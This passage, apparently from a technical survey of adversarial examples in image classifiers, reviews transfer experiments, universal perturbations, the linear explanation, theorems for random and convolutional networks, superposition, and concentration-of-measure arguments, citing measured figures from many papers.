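Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. For each network, they found the smallest change to each test digit that caused an error, then tried the altered digits on the other two networks. They repeated the test with every change scaled up from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1. The table gives the percentage of digits that each network got wrong.

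| Change to the test digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest for A | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Shortest for B | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Shortest for C | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Designed on A, lengthened to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Designed on B, lengthened to 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Designed on C, lengthened to 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

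The shortest changes transferred poorly, but the lengthened ones transferred well, even between networks that shared no training digits. This makes sense if the networks have large error regions in the same direction, with edges at slightly different distances. It is hard to explain with small pockets, because a longer change would overshoot them. A distortion of 0.1 is an L2 length of 2.8, close to the smallest distance between digits from different categories. Size alone doesn't explain the result, though, because random noise of that size caused hardly any errors.

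Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between different networks' decision boundaries. Along the adversarial direction, one digit network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the test digits, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or farther. Of the 44 perpendicular directions that fooled their fully connected network, about 25 also fooled a deeper one. For convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 carried over, so the shared region extended in far fewer directions. They also showed that transfer isn't inevitable by building a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear classifier and a quadratic one.

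Different networks also tend to give an adversarial image the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on adversarial digits generated from a deep network. When both models misclassified a digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time.

### One change for most images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answer on most images when added to them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through 10,000 training photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change the answer, they added the smallest further change that did, then brought the pattern back within a set size limit.

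With an L-infinity limit of 10/255, these patterns changed the labels predicted by six ImageNet networks on 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. Patterns built for one network and tested on another changed 39 to 74 per cent of the predicted labels.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared a universal pattern with random noise of the same L2 length, about 7.8. On CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, the pattern changed 85 per cent of answers, while the noise changed 10 per cent. They argued that if the boundaries near different photographs were oriented in unrelated directions, the best universal pattern would have to be about as long as random noise that causes errors, which is roughly ten times longer than their pattern.

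"Universal adversarial perturbations" looked for shared directions by collecting the shortest adversarial change for each of many photographs and extracting the 100 directions that best summarised those changes. A random mixture of these directions, with the same length as the paper's universal pattern (a single change that fools the classifier on most photographs), changed the answer on nearly 38 per cent of photographs not used to find the directions. Processing the training photographs in different orders produced different universal patterns, which were almost perpendicular to each other.

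Most of the wrong answers fell into a few categories, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these categories fill large regions of image space. However, the universal patterns have an L2 length of 7.8, nearly 90 times the median distance of 0.09 from an image to the nearest boundary of ResNet-50. They therefore provide evidence about what lies well beyond that boundary, but little about its fine detail.

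### Which picture fits which measurement

The isolated pockets described in 2013 are consistent with random sampling, which rarely finds an error close to a photograph. Broad regions are a much better fit for measurements that continue past the boundary, combine several adversarial directions, or reuse a change on another network or photograph.

The shape of the misclassified regions is less certain at the smallest distances. In the panda example, the poodle error was 0.189 away, but an untargeted attack found an error only 0.024 away, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If that boundary were flat, the network would label about 38 per cent of copies with σ = 0.08 noise "indri". A much lower share would mean that the nearest error sits in a thin spur, even if the regions farther out are broad.

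## Why one small step along the gradient can change the answer

A nearly flat boundary explains why a gradient attack finds errors that random changes miss, but not why the boundary is so close to the image. The oldest explanation for this closeness that is still widely used requires only a linear score and many pixels.

### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x, whose sign decides between two categories. An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most epsilon (ε) can lower the score most by subtracting epsilon wherever the weight is positive and adding it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then lowers the score, which falls by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this as εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size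 of a weight. The L-infinity size of the change stays at epsilon however many pixels there are, but the shift in the score grows with n.

For example, suppose an image has 150,528 values with a root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared value) of 0.5, and each value has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, chosen at random. The positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the score is typically about 0.01 × 0.5 × √150,528, or 1.9. Changing every value by one brightness step, 1/255, with the signs matched to the weights, shifts the score by 0.01 × 150,528/255, or 5.9, which is easily enough to flip the answer. A change of the same size with random signs typically shifts the score by only 0.015. In an image with 3,072 values, the typical score would be 0.28 and the matched change would shift it by 0.12, which is usually too little to flip the answer.

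This example works because the contributions to the score cancel. If every weight were 0.01 and every pixel value 0.5, the score would be 753, and a shift of 5.9 would not change the answer. So having many pixels is not enough, because the score also has to be small compared with the sum of the absolute weights. Finding out whether that is true of a trained classifier requires testing it.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel value by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. People can still read the altered digits, but the change has an L2 length of up to 7, more than twice the distance between the closest MNIST digits from different categories. In their photograph example, a much smaller change of about one brightness step per value made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel a panda.

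A deep network has no single set of weights w, so for GoogLeNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss instead. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing each pixel value by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. This works reliably only if the gradient at the original image roughly predicts how the scores change along the whole step. They argued that it does, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin described this linear explanation as generally accepted.

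### Theorems for random weights

Several groups have since proved that untrained networks, whose weights are random, are close enough to linear for this argument to work. Their theorems concern networks that output a single number, whose sign is the answer. An untrained network hasn't learned to answer correctly, so an adversarial example here means a nearby image that gets the opposite answer.

The distance in these theorems is on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the image and d is the number of pixel values. The linear case shows why. With random weights, the score w·x typically has a magnitude of about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, and a step along the gradient changes it by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to bring the score to zero.

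The required step is a constant times the image's norm divided by √d, which is its root-mean-square pixel value. For a 224-by-224 colour image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the norm is about 194 and √d is about 388, so the step is about 0.5 times the constant. A CIFAR-10 image with the same root-mean-square value has a norm of about 28 but needs a step of the same size. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the larger image's 150,528 values alters each by about a third of a brightness step.

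In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most images, following the gradient in very small steps changes the answer within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for any distribution of images, including those that another classifier could handle without adversarial examples, so the weakness comes from the network rather than the images.

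Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to change the answer of a network with one hidden layer and random weights. For ReLU networks, their proof covers hidden layers with more units than the image has pixel values, but not exponentially more. They also showed that the step in these ReLU networks can follow a direction that depends only on the weights, so the same direction works for different images, much like the universal perturbations that fool photograph classifiers. In simulations of networks with one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a step along the gradient flipped the answer every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result once they were large enough.

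*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the theorem to any fixed number of layers. In its bound, the constant in front of ‖x‖/√d grows exponentially with depth. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary, because a sufficiently deep random network gives almost the same output for every image and so has no adversarial examples.

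Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the remaining limits on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in every direction around the image. Montanari and Wu had to show this only along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses.

All these networks are fully connected, but most of the photograph classifiers in the experiments above are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too. The proof treats the channels at each position (red, green and blue in a photograph) as a vector and applies the same rotation to every vector. In the simplest version, half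 of the rotated copies of an image get one answer and half get the other, and in high dimensions nearly every copy is close to one that gets the opposite answer.

This proof doesn't show how to find the adversarial example, and the distance it guarantees depends on the number of channels, which makes it useless for photographs. The simplest version needs an even number of channels, and with four, its bound exceeds the norm of the image.

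### The 2026 proof, step by step

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed most of this gap. They proved that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step of constant length flips the answer of a random convolutional network on a given image with values no larger than 1. If most of the values are well away from zero, this length is of order ‖x‖/√d. The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability for some constants a and C:

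1. The output is at most a in absolute value. It is a sum of many random terms, positive and negative, that mostly cancel.
2. The gradient at the image has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient differs from its value at the image by at most C/3.

Suppose the output is positive and the step goes straight against the gradient. The output starts falling at a rate of at least C per unit of distance, and by the third fact, the rate stays at or above 2C/3 throughout the step. After a distance of 2a/C, the output has fallen by at least 4a/3. It started at no more than a, so it is now negative. For instance, with a = 1 and C = 0.5, a step of length 4 lowers the output by at least 1.33.

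The third fact is the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues assumed. To prove it, Daniely and Mehalel bounded the change in the gradient by a product of three factors. The first depends on the largest entry of the gradient and shrinks towards zero as the image gets larger, because the gradient spreads over more positions. The other two factors are how much each convolutional layer can stretch its input and how much the slopes of the units change during the step, and both stay bounded. The stretching was hard to bound because a convolutional layer reuses its weights, so it isn't an ordinary random matrix. They split each layer into separate blocks, one for each spatial frequency, that are small enough for standard methods.

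No attack could do much better in general. For a random linear score, flipping the sign already takes a change of order ‖x‖/√d.

### How far the theorems apply to real classifiers

The most serious limit of the theorems is that they assume random weights. Training changes both the scores and the gradient, and a network trained to separate its categories may give outputs much farther from zero than a random one. The theorems also cover only two categories and require the depth to stay fixed as the image grows. They leave the constants unspecified, so a scale of 0.5 could mean an actual step of 0.05 or 50.

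Daniely and Mehalel's conditions fit photographs poorly. They require smooth units, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. The number of channels mustn't grow too much from one layer to the next, and it must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. That logarithm is 10.8 for a 224-by-224 image, but a colour photograph has only three channels, and a typical classifier expands them to dozens in its first layer.

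Measured distances only partly support the predicted scale. The median distance to the nearest error was 0.09, about a fifth of 0.5, both for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and for a WideResNet on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. This match fits the prediction that the distance doesn't depend on resolution, although two networks are too few to test this well. Handwritten digits fit less well. Their median distance was 1.34, and their root-mean-square pixel value can't exceed 1, so the constant must be at least seven times larger for the digit classifier than for the photograph classifiers. The theorems don't explain this difference.

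Daniely and Schacham also tested networks of two to eight layers that they had trained to tell odd digits from even ones, with the images rescaled so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 digits, they found an error a few units away.

### What training changes

Training may leave part of the random starting weights in place. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer whose training images all lie in a linear subspace of image space. Each training update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training images, so it lies in the same subspace and leaves the perpendicular part of the weights at its random starting values. A change to the image in a perpendicular direction is multiplied by those random weights, so the network can be highly sensitive to it even though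 no training image varies that way. This is one mechanism for the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described.

The fewer dimensions the images occupy, the larger the guaranteed gradient in the perpendicular directions. Real photographs come close to lying in a low-dimensional subspace, as the theorem assumes. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 dimensions capture 90 per cent of the variance. If those 98 dimensions captured all of the variance and half the hidden units were active, the theorem would guarantee a perpendicular gradient of at least 0.49, which is about the same order of magnitude as in a random network.

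A large gradient doesn't prove that an error is nearby. The theorem that does prove this has a much stricter condition, that the perpendicular dimensions greatly outnumber the hidden units. For the CIFAR-10 figures above, that allows at most eight hidden units. Real photographs also vary slightly in the perpendicular directions, so training adjusts those weights somewhat. The account still suggests remedies. Starting with smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, made these networks more robust to perpendicular changes.

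The evidence conflicts on whether trained networks are nearly linear over the length of an attack. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within a piece of image space where the same units are on. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path to an adversarial image crosses many pieces, and that fast-gradient-sign directions cross more of them than random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

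Crossing into another linear piece of the network may change the gradient only slightly, because one unit in a wide layer contributes little to it. In the random ReLU networks that Bubeck and colleagues analysed, a single gradient step succeeds even though units switch on or off along the way. Whether a step succeeds depends on how much the gradient changes in total along it.

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) measured how much the gradient changes near an image, using two classifiers trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. They moved each test image in 100 small steps to the edge of the L-infinity budget, 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. It changed more in adversarial directions, but the average proportional change was nearly the same for both classifiers, even though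 ImageNet images are much larger. In the examples they plotted, the scores also stayed close to a straight-line prediction from the original image.

These results support approximate linearity, but robust training may have made the two networks more linear than ordinary ones. Linearity mainly explains why errors are easy to find, not how near they are. Networks can have nearby errors without being nearly linear. Bubeck and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks trained against single-step attacks resisted them but still failed against many-step attacks. And a nearly linear network will have no nearby errors, by the margin argument, if its gradient is small enough.

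### What the gradient points to

The gradient of a random network points in a direction unrelated to any category. In a trained network, the gradient partly reflects what the network learned from its images. There are two main accounts of what an attack exploits.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that photographs contain non-robust features, patterns that help predict the category but that an imperceptible change can alter. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using them. Their main evidence came from training a network on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong category the attack had aimed for. The network then classified ordinary photographs correctly. If the adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the network should have learned nothing useful from these labels. Montanari and Wu point out that this account is compatible with near-linearity,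 since a nearly linear score can depend on fragile patterns.

The other explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary images activate few features at a time, so the interference stays small, but an attack can activate many at once. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, activating each by 0.02 raises the target by 1. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

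Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small linear networks that picked the category with the most evidence in the input. They could calculate the true category after any change to the input, so they could tell real errors from changes that altered the right answer. With six categories squeezed into two dimensions, the attacks they found closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps, with an average cosine of 0.97. With as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The network was linear in both cases, so linearity alone didn't cause the errors.

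Attacks also transferred between networks because their features overlapped in similar ways. When the training data did not determine how features were arranged, 5 per cent of attacks on one network worked on another, compared with 98 per cent when correlations in the data forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between those categories. With CIFAR-10's ten categories in two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the network was only 58.7 per cent accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. CIFAR-100 is a fairer comparison because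 the narrow layer reduced accuracy only slightly there. The correlation was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. These correlations measure how well the overlaps predict the pattern of an attack, not how small a change is enough to cause an error. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They suggest that the network in the 2019 experiment learned something from the mislabelled images because the attacks had activated combinations of useful features. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

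Gorton and Lewis could test only the second of these effects in a real photograph classifier, because nobody can directly adjust superposition there. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for robustly trained versions of ResNet-18, which suggests that these versions have less superposition, though this is only an indirect measure. They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. An attack with many steps raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected from interference, but a single gradient step raised it only to 128.

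## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes nearby errors unavoidable

Near-linearity and superposition are properties of particular networks, but a more general explanation would apply to any classifier, whatever its design or training. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small, which mathematicians call concentration of measure. If photographs were spread out in such a space, a classifier that made a few mistakes anywhere would have one near almost every photograph.

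### Why a small set can be close to almost everything

Suppose each image is a random point in n dimensions whose coordinates are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Suppose also that a classifier gets 1 per cent of the images wrong, and that these errors are all the points beyond a flat boundary. The boundary is then 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the distribution, as in Ford and colleagues' calculation for noisy copies of a single photograph. Half of all points lie on the same side of the centre as the boundary, so they are within 2.33 standard deviations of an error, and 99 per cent of all points are within 4.65 standard deviations of one.

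The number of dimensions does not affect this calculation, but it determines the size of the cloud. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of n squared coordinates that average 1 each, so a typical point is about √n from the centre. In three dimensions that distance is less than 2, so a step of 2.33 is longer than it. In 150,528 dimensions it is about 388, and the same step is only 0.6 per cent of it.

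A flat boundary is the best case for the classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, any other arrangement of the same 1 per cent of errors would leave at least as many points within 2.33 of an error. Similarly, among plane shapes of equal area, a disc gains the least area when a thin border is added.

### The concentric spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on artificial data whose geometry they knew exactly. Each data point was a list of 500 numbers. Points in one category lay at distance 1 from the origin and points in the other at distance 1.3, in random directions, so the classifier only had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

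They then ran a gradient attack that moved each point back onto its sphere after every step. Each altered point therefore kept its original category and was as likely to appear in the data as any other point on that sphere. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In similar tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors once the network was well trained.

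Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that explains the short distance. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n. With n = 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 0.10. Doubling it requires cutting the error rate to roughly one in 600,000, and at one in 10 million the limit is still only 0.23. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, with up to 29 million parameters, on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit.

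On this data, the only way to push errors far away is to make fewer of them, though a network can avoid them entirely. One of the three designs had an ellipsoid as its boundary, so the researchers could calculate whether it stayed between the two spheres. With unlimited training data, it did. With a million training points, it crossed one of the spheres along most of its 500 axes. A test on 20 million random points still found no errors, because the faults on different axes cancelled out at almost every point. When the researchers started from a perfect ellipsoid, further training improved the average loss but made the worst cases much worse, and errors returned within 1,000 steps.

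### Theorems for any classifier

Three papers from 2018 extended the argument beyond spheres, each with its own assumption about how images are distributed.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assumed that images come from a concentrated space. This means that for any set containing at least half of the images, all but a small share α of images lie within a distance b of it. They then showed that if a classifier's errors make up more than α of all images, more than half of the images are within b of an error:

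1. Suppose instead that at least half of the images are farther than b from every error.
2. By the assumption, all but a share α of images lie within b of that half.
3. The errors make up more than α, so at least one of them must be within b of that half, which contradicts step 1.

The images within b of an error now make up more than half of the space, so the assumption applies to them too. A second step therefore reaches nearly all the rest. For spheres, Gaussian clouds and cubes, the distance needed, relative to the size of the space, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that when the parts of an input vary independently, an attacker can find such errors in practical computing time. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs are concentrated in this sense.

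*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* does not need the classifier to make any errors. It assumes that each category is spread out, so that its probability density is nowhere more than U times what it would be if the category filled the cube evenly. Take a category to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. With probability at least

1 − U·e^(−2πε²)/(2πε),

a random image from that category is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an image that the classifier puts in another category. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain, if U stays bounded as images gain pixels, this probability can approach 1 even when the average squared change per pixel is tiny.

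The guarantee depends on U. Its smallest value is 1, which describes static with independent pixels, and the formula then guarantees that 99.97 per cent of images lie within a distance of 1 of an error. If a category of CIFAR-10-sized images instead kept each of its 3,072 values within one half of the available range and was otherwise random, U would be 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. That is five times the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 photographs from different categories. Photographs are far more constrained than these images, which would make U larger still.

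In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image. They applied the Gaussian inequality to the random numbers, then worked out how far the resulting step moves the image. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, and no category holds more than half of the images, at least 83 per cent of images lie within 2L of one that the classifier labels differently. For images scaled to a typical norm of √d, this distance is small if L is much less than √d.

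The conclusion of the last two theorems is weaker than it sounds because they apply even to a classifier that is always right. If such a classifier changes its answer after a tiny step, the picture itself has changed category. The theorems would also apply to people. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision resists small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs. Daniely's result for random convolutional networks avoids this difficulty because its randomness comes from the weights instead of the images.

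### How concentrated real images are

The 2018 papers contain signs that geometry is not the main constraint on real networks. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and estimated its smoothness. Given that estimate, their theorem guaranteed that changes of up to 36 per cent of the typical image norm would be enough to alter the classification of a quarter of images. For ResNet-101, 1.4 per cent was enough. On CIFAR-10, the theorem's figure was 10 per cent, but 0.2 per cent was enough for an adversarially trained network. Fawzi and colleagues suspected that their estimate of smoothness made the theorem's figures too high, which would account for some of the gap.

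Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap for handwritten digits. They constructed a half-space that contained 1 per cent of MNIST digits and was 6.59 away from the average digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A classifier could therefore have about as many errors as this network, but five times as far away.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) generalized this kind of check in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a set that contains a given share of a dataset's images, with as few other images as possible that a perturbation within the budget could move into it. A classifier could in principle make all its errors inside such a set, so the set gives an upper limit on how much vulnerability concentration can force on a classifier with that error rate. Their search drew boxes around dense clusters of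 images and counted everything outside the boxes as errors.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans got much lower ceilings by searching over half-spaces. For each set, the table shows the percentage of test images inside it, then the percentage either inside it or within the budget of it.

| Images | L-infinity budget | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) |
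|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15 to 7.24 | 1.25 to 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72 to 8.13 | 5.14 to 5.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94 to 18.13 | 5.22 to 6.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28 to 28.83 | 5.19 to 7.34 |

Half-spaces work well as error regions because photographs vary far more in some directions than in others. If a classifier errs only on the brightest 5 per cent of photographs, an L2 change of 0.5 would push few others into the error region, because it can shift the average brightness of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.009. Prescott and colleagues proved the general version for Gaussian clouds that are stretched in some directions. In L2, a half-space across the most stretched direction grows most slowly, and its growth depends on the budget divided by the standard deviation in that direction. They also tested their search on an artificial cloud, where it returned 84.18 per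 cent and the correct answer was 84.13.

Attacks on real networks succeed far more often than these ceilings. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they succeeded on 52.96 per cent of images for a leading adversarially trained network of 2018. That network also made more ordinary errors, 12.7 per cent, but when Mahloujifar and colleagues allowed for this by searching for a larger set, it grew to only 29.21 per cent. On digits, the network's figure was 10.70 per cent, against 1.75 per cent in the half-space result for a similar error rate, which shows that the network was not close to being as robust as it could be. The boxes' figure of 8.28 per cent had made it seem close to that limit.

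The L2 figures are the most relevant to density. The 2019 search found a set containing 5.14 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, and expanding it to include everything within a distance of 0.49 raised that share to only 5.83 per cent. Paiton and colleagues tested 100 images that an ordinary ResNet-50 with a similar error rate classified correctly, and found an error within 0.5 of every one. At that distance, concentration of measure can explain only a tiny part of the vulnerability.

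One objection is that these searches don't take into account what the images show, so they can place errors wherever it is geometrically convenient, such as among the brightest photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that leading networks tend to make errors on images whose correct label is uncertain. Restricting the search to regions like these can only raise the estimated ceiling on robustness, and the paper argues that this makes the estimate more accurate. But the higher ceiling would then reflect the mistakes networks tend to make as well as the geometry of the images.

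### Room for a perfect classifier

The theorems that start from an error rate say nothing about a classifier with no errors, so it matters whether real categories are far enough apart for one to exist. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the smallest L-infinity distance between training images from different categories:

- 0.737 for MNIST, against a usual budget of 0.1
- 0.212 for CIFAR-10, against 0.031
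- 0.094 for SVHN, against 0.031, after the removal of three flawed images
- 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet, against 0.005, setting aside a few duplicates and noisy images

The last gap is 36 times the budget, well above the three-to-seven-fold range that the paper gives as its summary.

The paper proves that such gaps allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If images from different categories are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can label every point in the cube with the category of the nearest possible image. A photograph moved by less than r is still less than r from its own category and more than r from all the others, so its label can't change. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size.

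Nobody could build this classifier directly, because it requires knowing every image that could belong to each category. A rule that used only the training images would make many mistakes. The measured gap also depends on the sample. It was 0.27 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 0.212 in the full training set, and it would presumably shrink further with more images. The paper responds that test images were no closer to training images from other categories than training images were to each other, so close pairs must at least be rare.

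*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) derives a condition that data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose images are scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, and a classifier is right about nearly every image and stays right when the image is changed by up to an L2 distance of ε. Then at least one category must have nearly all its images in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions. This is because images that stay correctly classified must lie at least ε inside the edge of their decision region, and in many dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its edge. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1 per cent leaves only about 4 parts in 10^14 of its volume.

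Small volume is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since two categories could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues proved that robustness is possible if, with few exceptions, each category has its own small set at least 2ε from the others. They call such data "concentrated", meaning that it is packed into tiny regions. This is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, since the impossibility theorems need data that is spread out.

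An example on a sphere shows that the two kinds of result are compatible. One category lies within 0.1 of a fixed point and gets denser towards it, and the other covers the rest of the sphere. The density of the first category has no upper limit, so U is infinite and the formula with U guarantees nothing. Yet a flat boundary that separates the small patch from the rest of the sphere gives a robust classifier.

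Photographs look much more like this second kind of data. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that images of one category vary along only about 20 dimensions, so they would fill a tiny share of the cube. This conflicts with the assumption behind the most general impossibility theorems, though it doesn't show that the categories are well separated everywhere.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* also tested whether extra pixels are harmful in themselves. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a 2-by-2 block of identical pixels gives a 56-by-56 image with 3,136 values. This doubles every L2 distance between digits and, the paper proves, the distance at which errors become unavoidable. Yet ordinary training produced much more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits, so the added fragility came from training.

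Classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each, were far easier to fool than those for the enlarged digits, even after adversarial training. The paper attributes this at least partly to the photographs being more varied, which would bring the unavoidable errors closer to the original images. It calls the question in its title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the images, the norm and the size of the change.

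### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

No theorem so far shows that errors must be dense around photographs at the distances where attacks find them, and measurements strongly suggest that they are not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, concludes that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The main argument that nearby errors are unavoidable is now about learning, because robust classifiers may exist but be impossible to find with any reasonable amount of data or training.

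*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) argues that deep learning is unstable even though stable neural networks exist. The sphere experiment is a small example, since the perfect ellipsoid was available and training moved away from it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which the sign of one input value always gives the right category. For each problem, a learning method can easily find a linear rule that is 100 per cent accurate, and a classifier with 100 per cent robust accuracy also exists. The paper warns against concluding from these two facts that a learning method can find a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

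Robustness may require larger networks. A 2021 theorem by Bubeck and Sellke shows that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has enough parameters for the number and dimension of its training images. A large Lipschitz constant weakens any guarantee against nearby errors. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends this approach to classifiers whose output jumps from one category to another. Neither result rules out robustness, and both assume that the data satisfies an isoperimetric inequality, which photographs may not.

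Another result limits how well a classifier can be repaired after training. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes testable sanitization, a method that takes a classifier that supposedly has few images near its boundary and corrects it so that its answers are stable. The method guarantees stability within a radius √d times smaller than the one originally promised, where d is the number of input values. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, that factor is 388, enough to reduce a large margin to one far too small to see. No method of this kind can do much better without assumptions about the data, but one that used the structure of photographs might lose much less.

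## Whether each category fills most of image space

The theorems about unavoidable errors depend on how photographs are distributed, and photographs are too tightly packed for the theorems to explain the attacks. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation based on the network's categories instead. They argued that a network confidently assigns so many images to each category that any image, photograph or not, is close to images in every category.

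### Confident answers on unrecognisable images

A network's confidence in a category is its score for that category converted to a probability, so the confidences for all categories add up to 1. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that a network can be very confident about images that look like nothing recognizable. The researchers made these images with an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps any change that raises the network's confidence in some category.

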